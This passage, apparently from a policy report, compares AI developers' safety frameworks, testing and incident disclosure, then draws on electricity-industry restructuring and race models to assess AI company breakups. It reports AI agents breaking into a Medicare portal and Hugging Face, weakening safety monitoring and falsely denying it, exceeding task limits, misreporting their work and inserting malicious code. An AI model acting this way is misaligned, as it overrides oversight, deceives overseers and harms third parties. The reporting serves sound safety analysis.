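All seven large American companies that train their own models have a safety framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Having a framework therefore no longer distinguishes integrated developers from independent ones, but the frameworks vary in quality. The index's expert panel thought Anthropic's was the most detailed. Stelling and colleagues found that only Anthropic described a position similar to an executive risk officer, a senior manager responsible for risk.

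A framework restrains a developer most when it includes a promise to stop if the danger becomes too great. The Future of Life Institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had all weakened or abandoned such promises. Since February 2026, Anthropic's safety framework, which it calls its scaling policy, has committed it only to consider a pause, depending on what competitors do. One member of the panel thought this retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. The framework scores in the table do not reflect the change, because Stelling and colleagues assessed the previous version.

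OpenAI's framework also allows the company to adjust its requirements in response to competitors. According to the panel, Google has in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and Meta has retreated from its own. xAI's draft framework set specific limits on dangerous capabilities, but the final version of August 2025 left them out. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI had by then released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's limits on hacking ability.

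These changes fit the race models better than they fit a theory about ownership, since developers in both groups made them.

The frameworks are similarly weak on who can stop a release. Critics of integrated companies worry that executives with other products to protect will overrule the safety staff. The index found it unclear which body at Google could halt a release without the agreement of senior executives. OpenAI has no older business to protect, but its leaders can also override its Safety Advisory Group, the internal committee that reviews the risks of new models.

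### Time and access for testers

The strongest evidence of hurried testing at an independent developer concerns OpenAI. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had completed safety tests of GPT-4o in about a week to meet a launch date. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that staff and outside groups had recently had only days to test new models, down from several months. Someone who had worked on GPT-4 told the paper that testers discovered some of that model's dangerous capabilities only two months into the work. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient.

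OpenAI had no product division that needed those models to protect an older business, so competition alone can shorten testing. There is no equally detailed public account of how long Google or Meta planned to test each model, so it is hard to say whether OpenAI was unusual.

The index does allow a comparison of outside testing for five models released between November 2025 and the spring of 2026:

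- OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 to at least five organisations, including the American and British government institutes. None had continuous access for more than three weeks.
- Google used three companies for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the same limit of three weeks.
- Meta named eight organisations for Muse Spark, though some mainly helped to design tests and interpret the results.
- Anthropic named only Britain's AI Security Institute for Claude Opus 4.7.
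- xAI named no outside testers for Grok 4.1.

On this measure Anthropic, the best-rated developer overall, did less than Google or Meta. Meta also timed its outside tests better than OpenAI, finishing them before most of its staff could use the model. OpenAI's finished after GPT-5.5 was already widely used inside the company. The timing matters because a model can do damage before its release, as happened in July 2026 when OpenAI models still in internal tests broke into Hugging Face.

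Counting testers can also be misleading, because one government team with full access to a model's reasoning may find more problems than several contractors who can only send it questions. According to the index, none of the nine developers had paid independent experts to check whether its own safety tests were sound.

The independent developers OpenAI and Anthropic were the first to agree to US government testing, signing with the Commerce Department's testing institute in 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, and the department renegotiated the two older deals. The agreements allow officials to test models before and after release. The announcement did not mention Meta or Amazon. The gap of almost two years favours the independents, though it may partly reflect the government's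 priorities, since the White House had become much more interested in testing by the time Google signed.

### METR's review of Anthropic

In October 2026 METR published a review of part of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic had argued that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developer did not intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of safeguards or training.

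METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review shows that a high rank can mean little. Anthropic came first in both ratings, but the reason its models were probably safe in July will no longer apply as they become more capable. Ratings based on public documents can also miss problems. METR's opinion of Anthropic's monitoring got worse after it saw unpublished material, and outsiders with similar access to Google or Meta could reach the same result.

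### Developers that disclose more look worse

Fortune reported that by 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) misbehaving, most of them from May or June. In one case from June, an agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not tell the Australian government until September, according to Information Age. On 20 October, OpenAI described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so, ABC News reported.

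Anthropic and Meta have reported incidents in tests too, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Anthropic's models reached outside systems after staff accidentally left them connected to the internet. The article also describes a separate set of 19 unauthorised actions that the UK AI Security Institute recorded while testing models for hacking ability. They included attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into a public software project. Most of the 19 involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, and two involved an OpenAI model.

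Better monitoring and more honest reporting both increase the number of incidents a developer publishes, so these counts don't show that independent developers have the most dangerous models. Suppose one developer has 25 incidents in a year, detects 20 and publishes all 20, while another has 100, detects 10 and publishes two. The first publishes ten times as many incidents as the second, although it has a quarter as many.

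OpenAI's list is therefore evidence that its agents did things a careful company should have prevented, and that OpenAI told the public about many of them. The three-month delay in the Australian case shows that its disclosure was far from complete. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company that publishes nothing had no incidents, failed to notice them or kept them secret.

### Models held back

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was slowing the release of GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI expanded its tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. Eleven days later it paused some other work on models. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that unreleased models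 were showing "various degrees of misalignment".

Four days before that pause, Anthropic said it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies depended on outside investors and were preparing to go public, yet they reached opposite decisions about whether to pause.

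OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after announcing the delay. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached the critical level, meaning it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI limited the strongest hacking capabilities to a small group of trusted testers. It published its full safety report the same day and added clarifications six days later. In one, it warned that the absence of failures in its tests did not prove that the model was reliable in other settings.

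At the end of September, OpenAI cancelled its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding tool in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two tests, one of whether it stayed within the limits of its task and one of whether it accurately reported what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

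The cancellation is the best evidence against the idea that an independent developer cannot afford to wait. But it may have cost OpenAI fairly little, because the company could keep selling GPT-6 Astra and released another version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Customers also dislike a coding assistant that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold the model back. A stronger test would be whether an independent developer held back a model that customers wanted and that was dangerous mainly to other people.

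Anthropic faced something closer to that test in April 2026, when it restricted access to Mythos because the model could find and exploit serious flaws in widely used software. In June it publicly released Fable 5, a related model with more safeguards. Some of the independent developers' caution that summer came from US officials. The government restricted Anthropic's models and asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at first, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*. OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July.

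Employees may have influenced OpenAI too. Several senior safety staff left shortly before it announced its pause in August, and Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom told Axios that more researchers would have left without the pause. Staff at an integrated company can also resign, but OpenAI has no large business that would continue as normal if many of its researchers left.

Integrated companies have delayed chatbots and other AI features, as Google did with LaMDA, but mainly over reputation, privacy or accuracy. None has announced that it cancelled a model because it was too dangerous. They may have cancelled one privately, or their models may not have reached the same level of risk.

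### Whether ownership explains the differences

The first problem with any comparison is that there are so few companies. If two of five developers were independent and ownership had no effect on safety, the two independents would still rank first and second one time in ten. That is too often for such a ranking to support a firm conclusion.

The effect of ownership is also hard to separate from that of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have the strongest models and are the three best-rated developers. A company with a very capable model has more dangers to test for and gets more attention from governments and outside researchers. All three received a C+ on risk assessment, the area of the index most relevant to hurried testing. Having one of the strongest models therefore predicts a good grade at least as well as being independent does.

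Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because of concerns about safety, then chose an unusual legal structure and a detailed safety framework. Its good record may come from the founders' priorities rather than from the absence of a parent company. A court that forced the sale of Gemini could not ensure that the new owner shared those priorities.

The index is also partly circular. One of its indicators is whether a company's legal structure puts safety ahead of profit, so Anthropic gains points for its structure regardless of how it behaves. The effect is small, because the five American developers would rank in the same order without the governance grades.

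Both independent developers depend on integrated companies for investment and compute, so they are less separate than the comparison implies. Their record shows how developers behave with that support. It is weaker evidence of how they would behave without it, as they would have to after a breakup that banned these investments.

Comparing a company with itself over time avoids some of these problems. OpenAI rushed its tests in 2024 and cancelled a model in 2026, and no company in another layer owned it in either year. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth between the December 2025 and July 2026 editions of the index, with no change of owner. The panel noticed that Meta's attitude to risk had changed after a leadership reshuffle. Over the same period xAI fell from fourth to seventh, and SpaceX bought it in February 2026. xAI's safety team was already tiny before the purchase, which weakens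 the fall as evidence against integration.

Independent developers range from Anthropic, which has the highest score in the index, to Mistral, which has the lowest. If Google's model business became independent, outsiders could therefore infer little from that alone about how carefully it would test its models. They could probably infer more from its choice of leaders, the terms of its funding and the rules it had to follow.

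## What happened to reliability and safety when electricity companies were split

No government has yet split an AI company, but from the late 1990s many American states required or encouraged integrated electricity companies to sell their power plants. Economists have compared the affected plants and networks with unaffected ones. The results are some of the best evidence on how vertical separation affects safety, although electricity companies were not racing one another to build something new.

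### How states split the utilities

An integrated utility generated electricity, carried it over long-distance transmission lines, delivered it through local distribution wires and billed the customers. In *Retail Electricity Market Restructuring and Retail Rates*, Rose, Tarufelli and Upton describe the older system, in which state regulators let the utility recover its reasonable costs plus a return on its investments. When a plant was badly run, customers therefore paid for the replacement power and the owner lost little money.

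Congress tried to open transmission lines to independent power plants in 1992, but utilities that owned both lines and plants often obstructed their rivals. In 1996 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered utilities to run generation and transmission as separate units within the same company. *Divestiture Policy and Operating Efficiency in U.S. Electric Power Distribution* (Kwoka, Ozturk and Pollitt, 2008) reports that this did not stop utilities from exploiting their control of the lines. FERC then sought to hand control of the lines to independent grid operators, and many states pushed utilities to sell their plants. By 2000, utilities had transferred about 300 plants, with 22 percent of the country's generating capacity, to other companies or to separate subsidiaries. The failure of the 1996 order suggests that regulating how Google treats rivals, without changing what it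 owns, could also fail.

Some states also let customers choose who sold them electricity, while the local wires remained a regulated monopoly.

Critics expected the new plant owners to neglect maintenance. An owner selling power at market prices keeps every dollar it saves on staff and repairs, while the public bears much of the harm from an accident or a blackout. Separation can also make planning harder. An integrated utility can schedule plant repairs for a week when its lines can bring in power from elsewhere, but separate companies have to negotiate the timing.

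Nuclear plants caused the most concern at first, according to the 2017 article *Deregulation and Nuclear Safety*. The federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, commissioned *Effects of Deregulation on Safety*, a study of what had happened in aviation, railways and British nuclear power.

### Nuclear plants under new owners

At the end of 1998, utilities owned every American reactor. By 2007 they had sold 48 of the 103 to independent power companies. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2012) found that the sales and accompanying mergers raised operating performance by 10 percent, mainly because reactors spent less time shut down. The extra electricity was worth about $2.5 billion a year.

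In an earlier draft, Davis and Wolfram (2011) used monthly output from 1970 to 2009 to measure how much each sold reactor improved on its own past, compared with the reactors that utilities kept. Seven of the sold reactors had been shut for at least a year in the late 1990s and might have improved under any owner, but leaving out the reactors with such long shutdowns made little difference. *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation* (2019) confirmed the gain in output with more years of data.

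Higher output does not show that the plants were safe, since an owner can keep a reactor running by postponing repairs. The draft also reports job cuts that would have alarmed the critics, with employment falling by 18 percent at six sold plants, compared with about 6.5 percent at 24 plants that utilities kept. But Davis and Wolfram estimated that automatic emergency shutdowns, which usually follow an equipment fault or an operator's mistake, became slightly less common. Although the fall was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.09), they could rule out an increase of more than 5 percent.

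*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compares changes in several safety measures at sold and unsold reactors. Hausman reports in a summary for the London School of Economics that sold reactors had fewer unplanned power changes caused by malfunctions, fewer fires and fewer serious enforcement actions. Their workers also received less radiation. The estimates are imprecise because such events are rare.

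Hausman's explanation is that improving safety also helped profits. A safety problem can lead to a long shutdown, and at typical prices a plant with two large reactors loses about $120,000 in sales an hour while closed. An independent owner bears that loss, while a regulated utility could pass much of it on to customers. So the new owners had a strong reason to find faults early, even as they cut staff.

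Later work weakened the finding that safety improved. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) corrected what they saw as problems in the data and methods of research on emergency shutdowns. The effect of the sales became much smaller, and it was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to the criticisms in *Comment*. The two sides disagree over whether safety improved or stayed about the same, but neither found that it got worse.

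All of these studies count minor events. Hausman assumes that a plant with fewer fires and malfunctions is also less likely to have a disaster, but nobody can measure that risk directly. Hausman also thinks the result depends on a strict regulator with the power to shut down an unsafe plant, and might not hold for a plant whose owner expects to close it soon. Such an owner has little future income to protect, so it may skip repairs, like the AI lab with three months of cash left.

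*Unbundling the Atom* (Benson 2019) extended the comparison to nearly all of the world's nuclear plants and found large improvements in reliability in the United States and Canada, but modest ones or none elsewhere. Benson suggests that reforms work best when a plant's owner keeps the money gained by running it better. A study of American fossil-fuel plants, cited by Kwoka and colleagues, is consistent with this. Plants that utilities sold became about 2 percent more fuel-efficient, but regulators got the same improvement without a breakup at plants that utilities kept under rules that rewarded good performance.

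Reactor ownership also became more concentrated after the split. Most utilities had owned one or two reactors, but the buyers were specialists that bought multiple reactors, and three companies came to control about a third of the country's nuclear capacity. The same could happen in AI if existing developers bought the model businesses sold in a breakup.

### The companies that kept the wires

The utilities that sold their plants still had to deliver electricity. Kwoka and colleagues studied 73 distribution companies from 1994 to 2003, of which 28 sold most of their generating capacity. Eight sold because a state ordered it, and the other 20 chose to sell or agreed to as part of a wider bargain. They gave each company a yearly efficiency score based on its costs, the electricity it delivered, the number of customers it served, and the length of its wires.

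Efficiency did not change at the companies that sold their plants willingly. At the eight that sold under orders, it fell by about 20 percent from the second year onwards, based on following those eight over time. When Kwoka and colleagues compared them with companies that had kept their plants, the fall was only about 4 percent and its statistical significance was uncertain. A revised version of the study appeared in 2010 as Kwoka, Pollitt and Sergici's *Divestiture policy and operating efficiency in U.S. electric power distribution*.

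The difference between willing and unwilling sellers matters because a court that broke up Google against its will would be in the same position as the states that ordered electricity companies to split. But the study measures costs, and a company that spends more to serve the same customers may be wasting money or may be trimming more trees near its power lines, which helps prevent outages.

*Restructuring the Rate Base* (Cicala, 2022) criticises the study for leaving out the value of existing equipment, which accounts for most of the cost of a network. Cicala compared 44 utilities that sold plants against similar utilities nearby. Nine years after the sale, the average seller had $450 million (9.5 percent) more invested in its wires than it would have had otherwise. Regulators still let these companies earn a return on investment in wires, so the companies invested more in their remaining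 business. This is the opposite of the neglect critics expected, though Cicala does not claim that customers got value for the money.

Spending is also a poor guide to how often customers lose power. In *Power to the People*, Boylan (2016) studied 431 American utilities from 1999 to 2012. City-owned utilities spent more on network maintenance than investor-owned ones, yet storms disrupted their customers' supply more. Boylan compared types of owner and did not test the effect of splitting companies up, but the result is a reason not to judge a company's safety by its safety budget.

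There is less direct evidence on outages. In India, some states moved their power plants into separate companies that the state still owned, and unplanned shutdowns at coal plants fell by 25 percent, according to research that Benson cites. Ter-Martirosyan and Kwoka (2010) found that outages lasted longer when American regulators let distribution companies keep the money they saved by cutting costs, but that standards for service quality could prevent this. That study concerns price rules, which often changed at about the same time as ownership. It suggests that pressure to cut costs can harm reliability when nobody enforces minimum standards of service.

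### The Texas blackout of February 2021

Texas went further than most states. It separated power generation from the power lines, barred the companies that run the lines from selling electricity to households, and made customers in most areas choose a retailer. More than 200 people died in a severe freeze there in February 2021. The freeze left more than 10 million people without power, some for more than three days, and caused losses of up to $130 billion, according to the USC Price School.

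Both supporters and critics of restructuring could cite the event as evidence. *At the Precipice* (2021), a law firm's white paper published the following month, argued that deregulation had failed to deliver the reliable service its supporters promised. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, maintains that restructuring makes power plants more reliable because their owners earn money only when the plants run.

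The official investigation, by FERC and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the industry's reliability standards, covered Texas and neighbouring states to the north and east. Across the region, 1,045 generating units broke down, ran at reduced power or failed to start. Frozen equipment caused 44 percent of these failures, and fuel problems, mostly with natural gas, caused another 31 percent. Ice blocked the small pipes that carry pressure readings and built up on the blades of wind turbines. In 81 percent of the freezing failures, the temperature was above the minimum the unit was supposed to withstand.

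A nuclear reactor in Texas shut down automatically after a water-pressure sensor line froze. The shutdown was safe, but it removed a large source of power when the state most needed it.

FERC and NERC had recommended better protection against cold after a similar freeze in 2011, but owners could ignore the advice. In principle, the market gave them a good reason to follow it, because electricity prices in Texas could rise to $9,000 per megawatt-hour during a shortage. Suppose a three-day freeze happens once every ten years, and protecting a 300-megawatt plant costs $1 million a year. If other plants fail and the price stays at $9,000, the protected plant earns $194 million during the freeze, or an average of about $19 million a year. If other owners have also protected their plants, there is no shortage, and at a price of $50 the plant earns only about $1 million during the freeze. That averages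 $0.1 million a year, which is less than the protection costs.

So the market rewarded owners most for protecting their plants when other owners had not, and it could not be relied on to get every plant protected. The harm to households was not part of the calculation. According to a University of Texas report, summarised by UT News in *True Cost of Major Power Outages Remains a Mystery, Report Finds* (2021), utilities do not directly bear the human and business costs of long outages, so they have no incentive to consider them.

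Protecting a gas-fired power plant from the cold was also of limited use if its fuel supplier's equipment froze. Some gas producers had not registered their sites as essential, so the wires companies cut off their power during the blackout, and the loss of gas shut down more power plants. No single company was responsible for the whole chain from the gas well to the customer.

An integrated utility has a clearer reason to pay for protection, because its regulator can let it add the cost to customers' bills and earn a return on the equipment. The neighbouring regions fared much better, and Cicala notes that almost all utilities there are still integrated.

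| Grid operator | Structure of the industry | Largest cut in supply | Length of the cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERCOT (most of Texas) | Mostly separated | 20,000 megawatts | Nearly three days |
| SPP (Great Plains) | Integrated utilities | 2,718 megawatts | Just over four hours in total |
| MISO's southern region | Mostly integrated utilities | 700 megawatts | Just over two hours |

Ownership probably explains only part of this difference. Plants in the neighbouring regions also froze and ran short of gas, but their grid operators could import large amounts of power from the east. Texas had deliberately kept its grid almost separate from the rest of the country, and its connections could carry only about 1,200 megawatts. El Paso is better evidence for integration. It is in Texas but belongs to the western grid. Its integrated utility had invested in protection after the 2011 freeze, and very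 few of its customers lost power.

A freeze in December 2022 produced the opposite pattern. Utilities in the southeastern United States had to cut off 5,400 megawatts of demand. The largest of these utilities, including Duke Energy and the government-owned Tennessee Valley Authority, were integrated. The grid operator PJM, which covers many of the states that had separated generation, lost nearly a quarter of its capacity but avoided such cuts. Plants in both kinds of system were poorly prepared for the cold, so integration did not guarantee that owners would protect their equipment.

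### From voluntary to binding standards

For decades, American electricity companies wrote their own reliability standards through NERC and followed them voluntarily. On 14 August 2003, power lines in Ohio touched trees that the utility FirstEnergy had not cut back far enough. FirstEnergy's alarm software had failed, so its operators did not realise how serious the problem was, and the outage spread to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Investigators found that companies had broken several of NERC's standards, but NERC could not fine them.

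The U.S. Department of Energy's *The Relationship between Competitive Power Markets and Grid Reliability* (2006) notes that the official task force on the 2003 blackout concluded that restructuring had not caused it. The task force's main recommendation was to make reliability standards binding. Congress did so in 2005, and the first 83 standards became enforceable in June 2007, with fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. The standards applied to both integrated and separated companies. One of the first large penalties, $25 million in 2009, went to Florida Power & Light, an integrated utility, over a 2008 blackout.

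The new standards did not require power plants to prepare for cold weather, so owners could disregard the 2011 advice. Texas passed its own requirements a few months after the 2021 blackout, and the first federal ones took effect in 2023. FERC and NERC also recommended that plant owners have a way to recover the cost of protection, because a company that cannot afford to comply may close the plant instead. Local distribution networks are still outside the federal system, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Weather-Related Power Outages and Electric System Resiliency*.

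Large blackouts are rare, so it is hard to tell how many the American standards have prevented. Ordinary outages on local networks are common enough to count. *Regulatory impact on Quality of Electricity Distribution Services* (Weiss, Ravillard and colleagues, 2023) covers 143 distributors in Latin America and the Caribbean between 2003 and 2019. After regulators attached financial incentives to the quality of supply, outages became 45 percent less frequent, and the total time the average customer spent without power fell by 40 percent. Some of that improvement might have happened anyway as companies replaced old equipment. Still, the change is large, and regulators achieved it through these incentives, without changing who owned the companies.

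The electricity industry's experience supports the case for a safety floor in AI, but also shows that a floor can omit a known risk. American regulators made reliability rules binding after one disaster, but the rules did not address power plants freezing, which caused the next disaster, even though regulators had already seen plants freeze.

### Hatfield and divided responsibility

Britain split its national railway in the mid-1990s. Railtrack owned the track and paid contractors to maintain and replace the rails, while other companies ran the trains. On 17 October 2000 a rail broke under an express train near Hatfield, north of London, and four passengers died. Staff had known for almost two years that the rail was cracked. A replacement had been lying beside the track for months, but Railtrack and its contractors had not arranged to install it.

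Railtrack knew so little about the state of its network that it could not say where else this might happen. It imposed more than 1,200 emergency speed limits, which disrupted services for months, and the cost helped push it into insolvency a year later. Its successor, Network Rail, took maintenance back from the contractors.

The Hatfield train crash shows how a known fault can go unrepaired when one company owns the equipment, another inspects it and a third has to replace it. Nuclear reactors that were sold avoided this problem because the new owner took over the whole plant, along with responsibility for its safety. Hatfield does not prove that splitting the railway made it more dangerous overall, since fatal train accidents kept becoming rarer after privatisation.

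### What carries over to AI companies

The nuclear evidence is the most encouraging for supporters of a breakup, because a dangerous technology changed hands and its new owners cut staff and pursued profit without a measurable decline in safety. But those owners answer to a regulator that keeps inspectors at every plant and can order a reactor to close. AI developers face no comparable supervision, and their profits depend much less on safety.

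Reactor owners also had far less to lose by waiting than AI developers do. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that closes for a month of repairs loses about $43 million in sales at $60 per megawatt-hour, but it then sells as much as before, and no rival can use that month to take over the market permanently. In Gan's model of the AI race, a month's delay permanently lowers a developer's chance of winning. A reactor owner facing that risk might well have kept running a reactor with doubtful safety.

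The sales also added no reactors, so they are a fair comparison for a court order that gives Gemini a new owner. They provide no evidence about an order that splits Gemini's developer into two competitors.

Most electricity failures also stay within one region. The Texas blackout did not spread to the rest of the country, and engineers could study what had frozen and write new rules. After the kind of AI catastrophe that Gan and Polborn model, nobody would be left to do that. Reactors are a closer comparison because a meltdown can spread radiation across borders, but Hausman could not measure that risk.

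The problem of divided responsibility applies more directly to AI companies. Suppose a separated Gemini business rents data centres from Google, and someone copies the trained model out of one of them. Google can see unusual traffic leaving the building but may not know what it contains, and the Gemini business does not control the building or its network. Each could reasonably expect the other to raise the alarm. A breakup order could reduce this risk by making one company responsible for each safeguard and giving it the right to inspect the other's systems.

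The order in which governments act also matters. American states began splitting utilities in the late 1990s, but national reliability standards became enforceable only in 2007, and cold-weather standards only in 2023. Jayapal's plan would introduce separation and safety testing together. If Congress passed only the separation, the new companies could compete for years before anyone had the power to require safety testing.

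## Whether more firms make safety agreements harder

If no law sets the pace of AI development, a developer that wants more time for testing must persuade its rivals to slow down too or fall behind. Opponents of breakups argue that three developers can agree to slow down more easily than six can. A company can also legally order its own teams to pause, but two competitors that agree to the same pause may be breaking antitrust law.

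### Why numbers matter

Every party to an agreement needs to know whether the others are keeping it. Three developers form three pairs whose members have to check on each other, while six form 15. A larger group is also more likely to include a holdout. If each developer independently has a 90 percent chance of signing, the chance that all of them sign is 73 percent with three developers and 53 percent with six.

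Firms also gain more from cheating when the group is larger. Economists usually show this with a price agreement. Suppose several equal firms sell the same product and can together earn $120 million a month by keeping the price high. A firm that secretly undercuts the others wins every customer and takes the whole $120 million for one month. The others then cut their prices too, and no firm makes a profit again.

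| Firms | Monthly profit from keeping the agreement | Extra profit in the month of cheating | Lowest discount factor at which the agreement holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | $60 million | $60 million | 0.50 |
| Three | $40 million | $80 million | 0.67 |
| Six | $20 million | $100 million | 0.83 |

The discount factor, δ, is how much a firm values a dollar next month compared with a dollar today. With N firms, keeping the agreement brings each firm 1/N of the joint profit every month, which is worth 1/(N(1 − δ)) months of joint profit in total. Cheating brings one month of joint profit and then nothing. So the agreement holds only if

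δ ≥ (N − 1)/N

Almost any firm would meet this condition if the others noticed cheating within a month, because few firms value next month's dollar at less than 83 cents. The condition is harder to meet when cheating stays hidden for longer. If firms discount future profits at 10 percent a year, two firms can keep an agreement even if cheating would stay hidden for up to 7.3 years, compared with 4.3 years for three firms and 1.9 years for six. The number of firms therefore matters most when they can hide cheating for a long time.

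Breaking up one American company would only slightly change the lowest discount factor at which a safety agreement could hold. If a court split Google's model business into two competitors, the four leading developers would become five, and the minimum would rise from 0.75 to 0.80. If the agreement also had to include three Chinese developers, the same split would raise the minimum from 0.86 to 0.88. Giving Gemini a new owner would not change the minimum, because the number of developers would stay the same.

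### How a safety agreement differs from a price agreement

A firm that breaks a price agreement risks only its future profits, but a developer that breaks a safety agreement also increases its own chance of suffering a disaster. The developer may therefore keep the agreement even if nobody would retaliate.

But retaliation is a weaker threat in an AI race. When a firm cuts its price, its rivals can match the cut and win their customers back. A developer that secretly gains a six-month lead may keep it for good, and its rivals hurt it much less by speeding up later. Racing in response would also put the rivals themselves in more danger, so they might not carry out the threat.

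Cheating on a safety agreement can be harder to spot than cheating on a price agreement, because firms have to show their prices to customers, while a developer can train a model for months before outsiders learn about it. A holdout can also do more harm. A petrol station that refuses to join a price agreement takes customers from the others, but one developer outside a safety agreement could cause the disaster that the others slowed down to avoid.

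### Stopping when a rival stops

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said "I think so" when an interviewer asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this problem with two firms that each develop a technology until they decide to stop for good. In the model, further development can cause a disaster that ends both firms' profits, but using existing technology is safe.

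A firm continues whatever its rival does if the danger is small compared with the profit from going further. If the danger is large, the firm wants to stop, but only if its rival stops too. Suppose another month of development would raise a firm's future profits by 3 percent and carry a 4 percent risk of disaster. If one firm stops and its rival sees this immediately, the rival has no reason to continue. Both firms know this, so either can safely stop first. Fudenberg and Koh note that the same reasoning works for any number of firms, so many firms can still stop in time if each can see what the others are doing.

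The result is much worse when firms learn slowly that a rival has stopped. If the delay is long enough, both may race forever, which makes disaster certain. With a shorter delay they eventually stop, but each would rather wait until it has confirmed that the other has stopped.

In another version of the model, the outcome also depends on trust, because each firm suspects that its rival might be the kind that never stops. Both firms race until disaster when trust is low, while two firms that are willing to stop almost always do when trust is high. At middle levels of trust, they may stop immediately or never. Faster detection can at first make matters worse at these levels, because a firm then loses little by waiting to see what its rival does instead of stopping first. The model has only two firms, but a developer with five rivals has more reason than a developer with one to suspect that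 at least one rival will never stop.

### When racing and pacing are stable

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two firms with more freedom, since they can slow down, pause and start again at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction, g, of the firms' top speed. Disaster is possible only while the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research. Pacing means staying level with safety research, and racing means always going at top speed.

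Which behaviour is stable depends on how the monthly risk of disaster during a race compares with two limits:

(1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α

α is the rate at which racing raises a firm's own profits, and β is the rate at which a rival's racing lowers them. Suppose α is 4 percent a month, β is 3 percent a month, and safety research advances at half of top speed. If the risk doesn't depend on how far the firms are ahead of safety research, the limits are 0.5 and 2 percent.

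| Monthly risk while racing | Stable behaviour |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5% | Racing only |
| 0.5% to 2% | Racing or pacing |
| Above 2% | Pacing only |

Below the lower limit, both firms expect to earn more by racing, so neither would keep an agreement to slow down. Above the upper limit, a firm has a reason to slow down even if its rival keeps racing.

An agreement is most useful between the limits, where both firms would be better off pacing but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone if its rival is determined to race. In one of the paper's examples, a leader facing such a rival expects to earn only about 1.5 percent more by racing than by slowing down for a while, but that is enough to make it race. Faster safety research and more patient firms make pacing easier to sustain.

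These calculations assume that each firm can see the other's progress. If firms can hide a new model until they release it, a cheater can build a lead before its rival reacts. Between the two limits, an agreement survives only if that delay is short enough. With the same figures and a discount rate of 1.25 percent a month, the paper's formula gives a maximum delay of about nine months at a risk of 0.6 percent a month, and about three and a half years at a risk of 1 percent. An agreement is therefore most fragile when firms only slightly prefer pacing to racing.

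Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator such as METR could work inside each developer and report on models before release. That would shorten the delay, though every additional developer would need its own evaluators. Secrecy may also be more dangerous than Fudenberg and Koh assume. In their paper, a hidden model can't cause harm until it is released, but OpenAI's models caused harm before release when they broke into Hugging Face.

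Both papers cover only two firms in detail, so they do not show how much weaker an agreement becomes with six. They also assume that firms ignore harm to the public. Firms that cared about that harm would find it easier to pace themselves.

### When one developer slows down alone

A developer that cannot get an agreement could still slow down and hope that others follow. In Gan's three-developer model, this achieves only 27 percent of what a common rule would, because the two rivals cut the share of compute they use for capability only from 50 to 35 percent. If one developer instead makes a smaller cut, to 10 percent, the risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 68 percent, while a rule that held all three to 10 percent would lower it to 52 percent.

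When one developer slows down, its rivals are less likely to do the same if there are more of them. A slight slowdown by one developer improves the others' odds of winning the prize. That gives them more to lose in a disaster, but it can also make a further head start more valuable. Gan finds that, with N developers, the others slow down only if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times the business each developer would keep without winning. That is three times with three developers, eight times with four and 24 times with six. If the prize is smaller, the others speed up. The rule applies only to small changes in pace by one of several equal developers.

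Gan also describes a way to slow the race without an agreement on pace. If every developer immediately published its discoveries about capability, nobody could get ahead. In the model, they would then all choose the same pace as under a common rule, however many developers there were. In practice, developers publish late and keep some research private, and publication would also help foreign rivals. Developers would need a reason to publish when their competitors might not.

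### How a breakup changes the law on pausing

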